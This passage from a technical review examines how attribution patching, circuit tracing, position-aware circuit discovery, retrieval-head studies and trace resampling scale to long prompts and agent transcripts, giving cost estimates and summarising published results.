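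| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction works well on the indirect-object task in most models. It barely helps on factual recall, where errors of about half the range remain even on these short prompts. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error because the patch was too large for the approximation.

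Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the plain estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose error exceeded 50%. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors above 50%.

Whether the correction is practical on long texts depends on how many second-order terms one backward pass can calculate. The paper's main text gives two backward passes for each head, but an appendix gives two for all heads together. The first count must be right if the aim is to correct each head's separate effect, because changing all the heads at once mixes each head's own term with terms for every pair of heads, and those pair terms are irrelevant to patching one head alone. Zhang and Wang count 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, without distinguishing positions. At 30,000 tokens, treating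 each position separately gives about 31 million head nodes, and correcting all of them would bring back the computational burden of an exact sweep. The warning score doesn't remove that burden, because it includes the same second-order term that it is supposed to save the researcher from calculating.

Zhang and Wang's comparisons with other methods also need care. GIM did worse than the plain estimate on 12 of 13 tasks, but they scored it on single heads, and it is meant to predict the joint effect of several changes. In a smaller test on Pythia-410M, AtP* reduced the typical error on heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, while the second-order correction reduced it to 1.0%. However, they may not have tested the published method, because they wrote their own version of AtP*, describe GradDrop differently from Kramár and colleagues, and list AtP* as needing the same compute as the plain estimate.

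Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, take a simpler approach called Guided-AP. They noticed that the estimates for many components on the same prompt have errors in the same direction. For each layer they patch 256 neurons exactly. Of these, 64 are a sample spread evenly from the lowest estimates to the highest, and the other 192 are the remaining neurons with the largest estimates. They use the median error in the sample to correct the estimate for every neuron they didn't patch. On Gemma-2-9B this reduced the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with spending the same time exactly patching only the neurons with the largest estimates. On Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested, the reduction was 14% to 18%.

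In this paper's timings on Gemma-2-9B, the five-step version of the second-order correction was slower than exact patching. It took about 169 seconds to correct 256 neurons in one layer. Exact patching of all 14,336 neurons in the layer took between 53 and 125 seconds, depending on the task, and left no error to correct. The comparison may differ on long texts, where batching no longer speeds up exact patching as much.

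Zhang and colleagues also learned a correction from one set of prompts and applied it to others. The correction reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion, but increased it by 52% on indirect object identification in one model. Where it helped, it had to be used on about 500 to 2,700 further prompts before it saved as much compute as learning it had taken, and few researchers will have that many comparable agent transcripts.

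Neither paper tests long inputs. Zhang and Wang use sentences like the one about John and Mary, mostly with a single token changed, and leave changes to several tokens for future work. Guided-AP's tasks are indirect object identification, factual completion and subject-verb agreement.

As a first check on a long text, a researcher could run exact patching on a sample of 64 nodes, which takes about two minutes at 30,000 tokens. This would show whether the estimates are generally too high or too low, but it would probably not find important nodes that the estimates had missed. If 100 of the transcript's 960,000 residual-stream nodes mattered but scored near zero, she would have to patch about 29,000 nodes at random for a 95% chance of hitting at least one, which would take about 14 hours. If the number of missed nodes stays the same as the text grows, the number of patches needed rises in proportion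 to T. Patching random groups of nodes together can reduce that number, provided the effects within a group are roughly additive.

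## What happens to circuit tracing on longer prompts?

Circuit tracing tries to show what a model's activations represent on a single prompt and through which intermediate steps they affect the output, whereas patching and its gradient estimates show only which activations affect it. The result is an attribution graph, a map of the concepts active inside the model and their influence on one another. The number of items on the graph grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the number of possible connections grows with the square of that length. In 2025 the method's developers had not scaled it beyond prompts of about a hundred tokens.

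### Building an attribution graph

Single neurons are poor units for such a map because most respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore train a dictionary of features to imitate the model's MLPs. A feature is a direction in activation space that usually stands for a recognisable concept, such as Texas or the instruction to name a capital. In their dictionary, called a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Training penalises active features, so only a few hundred of the millions available are active at any position. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features.

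To trace one prompt, the researchers then:

1. Replace each MLP's output with the sum of what the active features contribute to it.
2. Add the difference between that sum and the true MLP output as a fixed error term, so that the altered model gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
3. Freeze the attention patterns, which means keeping every attention weight from the original run and treating it as a constant. They also freeze the scaling factors in the model's normalisation steps.
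4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.

After the third step, everything between two features consists of adding and multiplying by constants, so the contribution has an exact value:

edge weight = activation of the source feature × effect of one unit of it on the target

Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives a total input of 5. The graph might divide this into 3 from a "Texas" feature, 1.5 from a "capital" feature and 0.5 from an error term. Each feature node represents one feature at one position, so a feature active at ten positions has ten nodes. The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the likely output tokens.

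Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Their graph has a path from "Dallas" features through "Texas" features to features that promote "Austin", and a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento".

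The dictionary is trained only once, and the compute required doesn't depend on the length of the texts a researcher later traces. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training takes about 3,800 GPU-hours for a 9-billion-parameter model, roughly as much as eight exact layer sweeps over the 30,000-token transcript.

### Nodes and connections at four lengths

Ameisen and colleagues report an average of 235 active features per token for the largest Haiku dictionary. This count appears to cover all layers together. Their largest dictionary for an 18-layer research model averages 88 active features per token, so a prompt of about ten tokens would have roughly 900 feature nodes. Pruning typically removes about nine nodes in ten, and it left 55 in one such graph. If the 88 were a count per layer, that graph would have started with about 15,000 nodes, and typical pruning would have left far more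 than 55.

The following illustrative figures are based on an assumed 235 features per token at every length. The table of connections has one two-byte entry for every pair of feature nodes.

| Tokens | Feature nodes | Entries in a full table | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4,700 | 22 million | 44 megabytes |
| 1,000 | 235,000 | 55 billion | 110 gigabytes |
| 30,000 | 7.05 million | 50 trillion | 99 terabytes |
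| 200,000 | 47 million | 2.2 quadrillion | 4.4 petabytes |

Only about a quarter of the entries can be nonzero, because a source must be in an earlier layer and at the same or an earlier position. Storing only those entries would still take about 25 terabytes for the transcript.

Attribution patching needs only one backward pass because it measures effects on the output alone. Circuit tracing measures effects on every active feature, which takes one backward pass for each target node, so the number of passes again grows with T. Total compute therefore grows at least quadratically with T, as in an exact sweep.

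At 2.4 seconds each, 7 million ordinary backward passes over the transcript would take about 4,700 GPU-hours. Circuit tracing takes less time because each pass skips the MLPs and the calculation of how attention patterns would change, and covers only the layers and positions before the target. With these reductions, a complete graph would take a few hundred GPU-hours, about as much as exactly patching every layer at every position.

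The assumption of a constant 235 may not hold either. The September edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment on English paragraphs and their French translations. The researchers counted the features active in both versions of a sentence and divided by the number active in either. The overlap was usually higher for the last sentence of a paragraph than for the first. For unrelated sentences the difference was reversed, which is evidence against the explanation that later text simply activates more generic features. The researchers concluded that the model builds a richer representation of the meaning as it reads. The experiment suggests that preceding context affects which features are active, but it doesn't show that a feature's meaning changes with position or that the number of active features changes.

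### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers remove most of the graph before reading it. Ameisen and colleagues first take the absolute value of every edge weight and rescale the weights so that the edges into each node add up to 1. Each entry in the resulting matrix A is the share of one node's input that comes directly from another node.

Influence can also run through several nodes, and the strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If "Texas" supplies 0.4 of the input to "say Austin", and "say Austin" supplies 0.5 of the input to the output, that path has a strength of 0.2. Adding up the paths of every length gives the influence matrix:

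B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix. The researchers rank the nodes by their total influence on the output and keep the highest-ranked ones that together account for 80% of that influence. They then prune the edges in the same way, keeping those that account for 98% of the influence. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses the same threshold for nodes and 95% for edges.

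The size of the graph depends heavily on the threshold. For the prompt that asks for an acronym, the graph has 236 nodes at a threshold of 95%, 55 at the default and 27 at 70%. The completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph, is 0.87, 0.70 and 0.58 at those three thresholds.

The published code inverts the whole matrix I − A, which takes work that grows with the cube of the number of nodes. But ranking the nodes requires only their influence on the output, which a researcher can find by working backwards through the graph once. That work is proportional to the number of edges, and for long texts storage then becomes a tighter limit than computation.

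For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues build only part of the graph. They start at the output and calculate the incoming edges of the nodes that currently look most influential. Then they update the ranking and repeat until they have explored a set number of nodes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits attribution to the 7,500 most influential feature nodes, partly because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

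With a fixed limit, the number of backward passes no longer depends on length. Exploring 7,500 nodes of the 30,000-token transcript takes at most five hours, and the connections among them take up only 112 megabytes. A 20-token prompt has fewer than 7,500 nodes in total, but 7,500 is only 3% of the features on a 1,000-token prompt and 0.1% of those in the transcript. That may be enough if the output depends on a few passages. If the influence is spread over thousands of positions, most of it will lead back to unexplored nodes. Ameisen and colleagues count unexplored nodes as errors, so the researcher can at least see how much is missing.

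A graph also explains only one output token, so explaining every token of a 500-token final message would take 500 graphs. A researcher could store and reuse the connections between features, because they don't depend on which later token she wants to explain, but she would have to rank, prune and read the nodes again for each token. She could graph only the most important token, but a model's reasoning often runs over sentences or paragraphs in which no single token is clearly decisive. Lindsey and colleagues list this among the cases where their method fails.

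### Reading the graph

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. To label a feature, a researcher looks at texts that activate it, the tokens it promotes and the features it connects to. She then groups features that play the same role on this prompt. Lindsey and colleagues often found the same feature active at many nearby positions with similar connections, which makes some of the grouping easy. But Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic ways of grouping nodes, and none produced all the groups they needed.

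Lindsey and colleagues say a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, with follow-up experiments taking more time. They also describe the work as a slow manual process that can take over an hour, and warn that it may not work at all for longer or more complex prompts. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic put the time needed at a few hours for prompts of only tens of words.

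If pruning removed nine nodes in ten at every length, a 1,000-token prompt would still have 23,500 nodes and the 30,000-token transcript 705,000. At ten seconds per node, a researcher would need 65 hours to read the first graph and about a working year to read the second. These estimates are rough, because the share of nodes removed depends on prompt length and the researcher can prune harder by accepting a less complete explanation.

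Some of this labour could be automated. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group and label nodes with less human work. A post on the project, *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, reports evidence only from short factual prompts on a 2-billion-parameter model and makes no claim about long chains of thought. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), human experts still derive the final circuit from the graph.

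In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they said the figure was hard to determine precisely. Those prompts were within the hundred-token range, and there is little reason to expect a higher rate on long ones. They are also cautious about using the method to check a model for deception or hidden goals, because of the "very significant likelihood" that it would miss the computation that matters. A graph that contains nothing suspicious is therefore only weak evidence that the model is safe.

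One reason tracing fails is that gaps in the dictionary accumulate along a path. On one short prompt in Ameisen and colleagues' tests, the completeness score before pruning was 0.80, but only 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens. The rest started at error nodes, which have no inputs and no interpretation. If features supplied 80% of the input at each step, only about a third of the influence would run entirely through features after five steps. Lindsey and colleagues accordingly list long internal chains of reasoning as another case where tracing fails. Tracing can also fail on unusual text. When a request for malware was misspelled, almost all the nodes at the garbled tokens were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused. Logs and program output in agent transcripts might cause similar gaps, though this is conjecture.

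### Why frozen attention matters more in a long text

Freezing the attention patterns makes the edge weights exact, but the graph then accounts for the information that moved between positions without explaining why the model attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". Their graph has an edge from the first "Sally" to the output but doesn't explain how the model found it. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph links the answer "B" to the option marked "B" without explaining how the model recognised 1945 as correct. They found the graph essentially useless in many cases like these.

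In a short sentence, a reader can often guess why a head attended to one of a dozen words. Guessing is harder for a head near the end of the 30,000-token transcript, which can attend to nearly 30,000 positions. Suppose an agent edits the wrong file after the correct path and an outdated one have each appeared several times in its tool results. A graph with frozen attention would connect the outdated path to the agent's command, but anyone could have guessed that connection from the text. The graph would not explain why the model used that path instead of the correct one, because that depends on the attention scores, which the method treats as constants. Lindsey and colleagues also list copying an earlier word as a failure case, and coding agents constantly copy file names, commands and error messages.

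The usual checks don't expose this problem. When Ameisen and colleagues change a feature to test a graph, they hold the attention patterns at their original values. They found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of removing the first feature. The correlation supports the rest of the graph, but it can't reveal an effect that depends on a change in attention.

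Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a partial repair in July 2025. Since an attention score is the product of a query and a key, it splits into separate terms if each position's residual stream is a sum of features:

attention score = sum over all pairs (query-side feature, key-side feature) + terms for biases and errors

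The largest terms show which combination of features produced the attention. In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the feature for names of aunts and uncles at "Sally", only in the keys of those heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. On the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to features that mark a correct answer.

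The researcher also needs to know which heads carried a given edge. At each layer between two features, information can pass through a head or stay in the residual stream. With 32 heads per layer, that makes 33 options per layer and about 39 million paths over five layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a separate dictionary on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. The edges through the MLPs are then no longer linear, so they may be accurate only very close to the prompt being studied. Using a dictionary at every layer probably also adds nodes, because information that persists through many layers needs a node at each one.

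The number of new terms also grows with length. If 100 features are active at each of two positions, one head has 10,000 terms for that pair, which a computer can easily sort. But positions compete for a head's attention, so a head may attend to one position because something lowered the scores of the others. Comparing all the candidates for one head at the end of the transcript involves 300 million terms. Looking only at the highest-scoring positions would reduce the number, but would miss a passage whose score was low because some feature suppressed it. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to find such effects.

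They also don't show what happens when several names fit and the model should choose the most recent. Many models rotate queries and keys according to position, so their attention scores depend partly on the distance between tokens, which the features don't represent. In a long transcript with repeated file names, that distance could determine which name the model copies.

Frozen attention remains common. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) all use it, and the last of these appeared a year after the repair.

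### Graphs for longer texts

Graphs are easier to extend to long texts when their nodes are larger than single features. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly used short prompts or toy settings, and studies model failures on commonly used benchmarks instead. It takes the logit difference between the wrong token the model chose and a correct alternative, and divides it among the input tokens and the model's internal states. The method is based on layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score back through the network according to fixed rules. An extension of the method builds graphs across layers for long inputs.

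*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) also uses the term "attribution graph", but for a different kind of graph. It is built with methods that score how much each earlier token contributed to a later one, and it has no dictionary features. The graph includes the influence of generated tokens on one another. Methods that relate every generated token directly to the prompt omit this influence.

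A graph with one node per token has 30,000 nodes for the transcript and at most 450 million connections, which take up 0.9 gigabytes. It can show which passage influenced an answer, but the researcher still has to work out what information the model used from it.

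## Why do most circuit studies use short prompts?

Most circuit studies use prompts of no more than a sentence or two, partly to save compute but more because short prompts make the experiments easier to design. Researchers need prompts that match token by token, an answer they can score and a task with a clear mechanism, and short templates make all three easier to get. Studies with narrower aims than tracing a circuit have run interventions on contexts of more than 100,000 tokens.

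### How long the prompts are

Wu and Barez (2025) observe that most studies cover only simple patterns, such as identifying an indirect object or completing a later year. Their paper, *Query Circuits*, analyses multiple-choice exam questions instead. Other recent studies add new tasks, but their prompts are not much longer. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026) examines whether a model continues a sentence with "them" or with a singular pronoun. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) includes subject-verb agreement, and *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) has a model copy a string of letters.

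The table gives approximate lengths in tokens for prompts printed in these studies and in three discussed earlier. Each common word, punctuation mark or copied letter counts as one token, and start markers are not counted.

| Study | Year | Task | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 2022 | Indirect object | 14 |
| Haklay and colleagues | 2025 | Indirect object | 14 to 15 |
| Haklay and colleagues | 2025 | Later year | 12 |
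| Haklay and colleagues | 2025 | Whom a pronoun refers to | 21 |
| Lindsey and colleagues | 2025 | Capital of the state containing Dallas | 10 |
| Draye and colleagues | 2025 | Copying letters | 36 |
| Wu and Barez | 2025 | Medical multiple-choice question | over 80 |
| Dang and colleagues | 2026 | Singular or plural pronoun | 11 |
| *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* | 2026 | Subject-verb agreement | 4 and 8 |

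All seven studies trace a circuit or an attribution graph and print at least one prompt whose tokens a reader can count. They are a convenience sample, which probably leans towards short prompts because papers are more likely to print those in full. For example, Wu and Barez print only part of their medical question, and that part alone has more than 80 tokens. Some of the studies, including the one by Lindsey and colleagues, also use longer prompts than the ones listed.

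### How much of this is cost?

Exact edge patching takes a lot of compute even on one sentence. Haklay and colleagues count an average of 25.7 million edges for Llama-3-8B on their indirect-object sentences. A pass over 15 tokens takes about 0.6 milliseconds on the GPU assumed earlier, so patching every edge would take more than four hours for one pair of sentences and about 2,100 GPU-hours for the 500 examples they used.

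Coarser patches and gradient estimates take far less time. By the same arithmetic, patching every layer at every position of a 200-token prompt takes 51 seconds for one pair and about seven hours for 500 pairs. A laboratory could easily use prompts ten times as long as most of those in the table. Computing time therefore doesn't explain why so many prompts have 15 tokens instead of 200, though it does explain why nobody patches every position of a 30,000-token transcript.

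### Matching the prompts

Templates make it easy to write clean and corrupted prompts that line up token by token. Dang and colleagues change "Mary and her sister" to "Mary and her bike", use only single-token names and nouns, and keep all sentence openings the same length. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) corrupts an arithmetic prompt by replacing it with another problem that has the same form and token length but an unrelated answer.

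Longer texts can be matched too. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) patch every layer and token of prompts that contain short Python functions. They wrote 45 sets of three functions. In the first version, the code does what its name or comment suggests. In the other two, they change either the description or the code so that the description and code conflict, for example by replacing "even" with "odd". Each change affects one or two places and keeps the token count the same in all four models they tested.

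A researcher could swap one word of a 30,000-token transcript in the same way, but it would be hard to choose a swap that isolates the behaviour. Swapping a name shows how the model keeps track of names, whereas no obvious swap would show why an agent gave up on one explanation of a bug and tried another.

Even a simple template that works on one model may not work on another. The later-year task relies on a tokenizer that splits a year such as 1741 into "17" and "41", as GPT-2 small's does. GPT-2 small completes every prompt correctly, but Llama-3-8B completes none correctly because its tokenizer splits the year into "174" and "1".

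Researchers don't need a second text if they replace an activation with zero or with an average over many prompts. Haklay and colleagues used averages for the pronoun task because they could have corrupted it in several reasonable ways, and each would have isolated a different part of the mechanism. Replacing activations this way addresses a broader question than comparing two specific texts. With more computing power, researchers could try more comparisons, but they would still have to work out which one is right.

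### Scoring the answer

Most circuit studies measure the model's preference between two single tokens. This limits the output much more than the prompt, since a question about a long document can also have a one-word answer. It makes behaviours that take a whole paragraph to express much harder to study.

One workaround is to find a point in a longer output where a single choice matters. Abdelsalam and colleagues study the unit tests a model writes by putting the generated test into the prompt up to "assert compute(4) ==" and measuring which value the model prefers next. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly scores the token at one step of an argument, such as the choice of a premise.

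Researchers can also score an internal direction instead of a token. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studies models trained on narrow sets of harmful advice, such as bad medical recommendations. It pairs each of 69 prompts with an acceptable response and a harmful one, and uses 50 of them to find directions in activation space associated with the harmful behaviour. The researchers can then rank heads by their effect on a direction. This gives them one number for a behaviour spread over many tokens, but the ranking's usefulness depends on how well the direction captures that behaviour. A larger budget would let them score more tokens or test more directions, but they would still have to decide what counts as the behaviour.

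### Finding one mechanism

Researchers also choose short tasks because they expect each one to have a single, recognisable mechanism. A multiple-choice exam question may combine reading, recall, comparison and a preference for certain answer letters.

Wu and Barez show that standard methods work poorly on such questions. On astronomy questions, a gradient method needed about 100,000 of the 386,713 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct before its circuits did better than randomly chosen edges. The usual recovery score was also unreliable. On one marketing question, the model scored −0.04 on the original prompt and −0.16 on the corrupted one, a gap of only 0.12. A circuit that scored 0.10 therefore had a "recovery" of more than 200%, even though it behaved differently from the model. This circuit gets zero on their replacement score, which penalises deviation from the model in either direction.

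Natural questions may still have small circuits, despite the gradient method's poor results. Wu and Barez noticed that a circuit found on a paraphrase sometimes explains the original question better than the circuit found on the question itself, so they developed a method that samples several candidate circuits and keeps the best. On average, a circuit with 1.3% of the model's edges then recovered about 60% of the model's performance on an exam question. More computing power helps here because it lets the method sample more candidates.

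A simple task also doesn't guarantee a single circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five small models, varying only how common the copied tokens were. The circuits contained different edges, but edges specific to one set of tokens also worked on the others. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found that a circuit from one subject-verb agreement sentence reversed GPT-2's preference on another, from 0.12 in favour of the correct verb form to 0.22 against it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a circuit that works well in one setting may not describe a mechanism for the whole task.

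Averaging over many examples reduces this kind of noise. When Wu and Barez limited circuits for the indirect-object task to 1,000 edges, circuits found on single sentences recovered less than half of GPT-2 small's performance on average, while one found on the whole dataset recovered about 65%. The examples must all be of the same task, and the easiest way to produce them is to fill in a short template.

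### How position-aware circuit discovery handles different lengths

Templates also ensure that a given token position, such as position 10, plays the same role in every example. Researchers need this alignment to average scores position by position. Most automatic methods avoid the need for it by adding up each edge's scores over all positions, but Haklay and colleagues identify two ways in which this summing hides mechanisms.

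When an edge's scores are summed across positions, positive and negative scores can cancel. If an edge scores 10 at the second "John" and −9 at the last word, its total is only 1, even though it matters at both positions. Many small effects can also outweigh one large effect. An edge that scores 1 at each of 15 positions gets a total of 15 and ranks above an edge that scores 10 at one crucial position and zero elsewhere.

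Both problems affect edge rankings in practice. For GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, allowing cancellation changed 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, while using different subsets of the data changed 3.9%. Adding up an edge's scores across positions instead of taking the highest one changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% for different subsets.

Position-aware circuit discovery scores each edge separately at each position. To compare examples of different lengths, it uses a schema, which is an ordered list of named spans that together cover the whole prompt. In a sentence about when an event took place, "war" and "Black Plague" can both fill the "subject" span, although one is longer than the other. The method then works as follows:

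1. Estimate the effect of every edge between the actual tokens of each example.
2. Add up the scores of all the edges that connect the same components and the same two spans, and average these totals over the examples.
3. Build a circuit from the highest-scoring connections between spans, working backwards from the output.
4. Test the circuit on each example by keeping the token-level edges that belong to the chosen connections and replacing the rest.

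On the later-year task, the position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary circuits and reproduced the model's behaviour about as well. On the indirect-object and pronoun tasks, they also matched the model's top answer at much smaller sizes. Part of this reduction in size follows from the definition of an ordinary circuit, which has to include an edge at every position even if it needs that edge at only one.

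Haklay and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, write the schemas and apply them to the examples. Claude sometimes grouped tokens that the model under study processes differently. For example, it grouped all four digits of a year, while the human-written schema separated the first two from the last two. When the researchers also told Claude which tokens most affected the output, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human-written schemas.

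These results come from prompts of roughly 12 to 21 tokens, and two features of the method make it hard to apply to long transcripts. The method scores individual tokens before a schema groups the scores, so the schema makes the circuit smaller without reducing the work of scoring. The same spans also have to appear in the same order in every example, so even the indirect-object task needed two schemas, one for each order of the names. Two agents repairing different bugs will rarely take the same steps in the same order.

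### What made longer contexts manageable

Researchers have run causal experiments on longer texts by asking narrower questions. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) studied how models answer a question about a text they have just read. Their 15 datasets, called ORION, cover tasks from answering questions about stories to understanding code. They tested 18 models released between 2019 and 2023, ranging from 125 million to 70 billion parameters.

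Suppose one prompt asks for the city in a story set in Valencia, and another asks for the main character in a story about Bob in Paris. Variengien and Winsor copy the residual stream at the last position of the first prompt into the second. In Pythia-2.8B, the result depends on the layer:

- Before layer 13, the patch has no effect and the model answers "Bob".
- Around layers 15 and 16, it answers "Paris", which combines the first prompt's question with the second prompt's story.
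- After layer 27, it answers "Valencia", because the patch carries over the first prompt's answer.

The same middle-layer effect appeared in 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task tested. The patched vector therefore seems to encode the question in a form that the model can apply to a different text. The effect persisted even when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the two prompts don't need matching tokens in this experiment.

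It also needs few patches. Patching only the last position of the 8-billion-parameter example model takes 32 runs, one per layer, whatever the prompt length. With the earlier keys and values stored, each run recomputes a single position. For two 30,000-token texts, nearly all the time is spent reading each text once, about 4 seconds in total. The experiment doesn't show what happened at the earlier positions, where Variengien and Winsor suspect the model does much of its interpretation of the question. Their stories are also short by current standards. Those in the simplest task fit within the 1,024 tokens that GPT-2 small can read, and it answered every question in that task correctly.

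Research on retrieval heads covers much longer contexts. These are attention heads that copy relevant information from earlier in the text into the answer. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes the usual way to find them. Researchers hide a short passage, the needle, in a long text made up of irrelevant passages, and ask the model a question that the needle answers. A head counts as copying a token if it attends most strongly to that token in the needle while the model writes it. Its score is then

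retrieval score = needle tokens the head copied / all tokens in the needle

averaged over many tests. This requires no interventions, only the attention weights from ordinary runs. Researchers then disable the highest-scoring heads together and check whether the model still finds the needle.

*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) ran this test at lengths up to 128,000 tokens on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both text and images. Disabling the 58 highest-scoring heads caused severe failures at every length; the control was disabling 58 randomly chosen heads. On tasks of 100,000 to 131,000 tokens, disabling heads found at 8,000 tokens cut accuracy to 0% for images and 9.1% for text. Researchers may therefore be able to find some important heads on short prompts and confirm their role on long ones. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), disabling retrieval heads in OLMo-2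 eliminated recall, while disabling the same number of other heads had no effect. The difference was smaller in a Qwen model.

Each intervention in these studies disables a head at all positions at once, so the number of interventions doesn't grow with text length. *SEAL* (2025) tested heads one at a time in a model with a 32,000-token context and found that disabling some of them improved retrieval. Testing all 1,024 heads of the 8-billion-parameter example model this way on one 30,000-token text would take about half a GPU-hour, while patching each head at each position would take 15,000 GPU-hours.

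A study can keep some information about position by choosing a few positions in advance. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) examines models that reason step by step while counting items in a long context. It disables heads that contributed causally to naming the next item, starting just before the model names it, then lets the model write up to 256 more tokens. It scores the output by searching for the names of cities and flowers, so it doesn't need a one-token answer.

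All of these methods depend on knowing roughly what to look for. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the usual retrieval score counts only exact copying, so it can miss heads that help the model paraphrase a passage or reason about it. Ranking components by correlation can also put the wrong ones first. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026), a correlational ranking and a causal test agreed on the most important neuron in only one of five models.

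The needle test also makes a long text unusually simple, because almost everything in it is irrelevant by design and the researcher knows where the answer is. But in an agent transcript, a decision may depend on an instruction, several files and an error message that are thousands of tokens apart, and the researcher may not know which of them mattered.

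## What changes when the model wrote the text being analysed?

Each sentence of a reasoning trace depends on the sentences the model wrote before it. Patching a stored trace doesn't capture this dependence, because every later token stays as the model originally wrote it. To see how the model would have continued after a change, a researcher has to regenerate the rest of the trace, usually dozens of times from each point. The number of tokens generated grows with the square of the trace's length.

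### Fixed-text and regenerated effects

Suppose a question asks how many bulbs are left after a caretaker uses 20 from seven boxes of 12, and a model writes:

1. Seven boxes of 12 hold 74 bulbs.
2. So the caretaker starts with 74 bulbs.
3. Taking 20 from 74 leaves 54.
4. The answer is 54.

The first sentence contains an error, since 7 × 12 is 84. A researcher corrects it, leaves the other sentences unchanged up to "The answer is", and checks which number the model predicts next. The text now contains "84" once, then "74" twice and "54" once, so the model will probably still answer 54. The fixed-text effect of an intervention is its effect when all later tokens stay as originally written, and here it is close to zero.

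If the researcher deletes everything after the corrected sentence and lets the model generate the rest again, the model will probably continue from 84 and answer 64. This is the regenerated effect, the effect of an intervention when the model rewrites the later tokens, and it is large here.

The fixed-text effect measures how much the answer still depends on a step, given everything the model wrote afterwards. The regenerated effect measures how the outcome would have differed if the model had written something else at that step. A researcher needs the regenerated effect to find out why the model got the question wrong.

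Activation patching on a stored trace can understate a step's influence for the same reason. Patching the first sentence changes what later positions read from it through attention, but the "74" in the second and third sentences is still part of the input, so later positions can read the wrong number from there. Long traces may repeat intermediate results more often, which would make the problem worse.

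A fixed-text effect can also be too large. If the researcher deletes a calculation and requires an immediate answer, the model may fail even though it would have redone the calculation if allowed to keep writing.

The distinction applies to agents too. *Project Ariadne* (2026) defines its intervention as replacing one step of an agent's reasoning and resampling all later steps. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from a search agent's results and replays the run from that point.

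### Resampling a trace sentence by sentence

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured regenerated effects by resampling, which means generating many continuations, or rollouts, from the same point. The experiments used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, and ten difficult questions from a competition mathematics dataset. The model answered each question correctly between 25% and 75% of the time, so there was variation to explain. The 20 traces, one correct and one incorrect per question, averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

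For each sentence in a trace, they:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and generate 100 rollouts, each of which starts with a newly written sentence in its place.
2. Cut the trace just after the sentence and generate 100 rollouts from there. These also serve as the first set for the next sentence, so the method takes about 100 rollouts per sentence, not 200.
3. Discard rollouts from the first set if the new sentence means much the same as the original. A separate model turns both sentences into vectors, and a rollout stays only if their cosine similarity is below 0.8, the median in the dataset.
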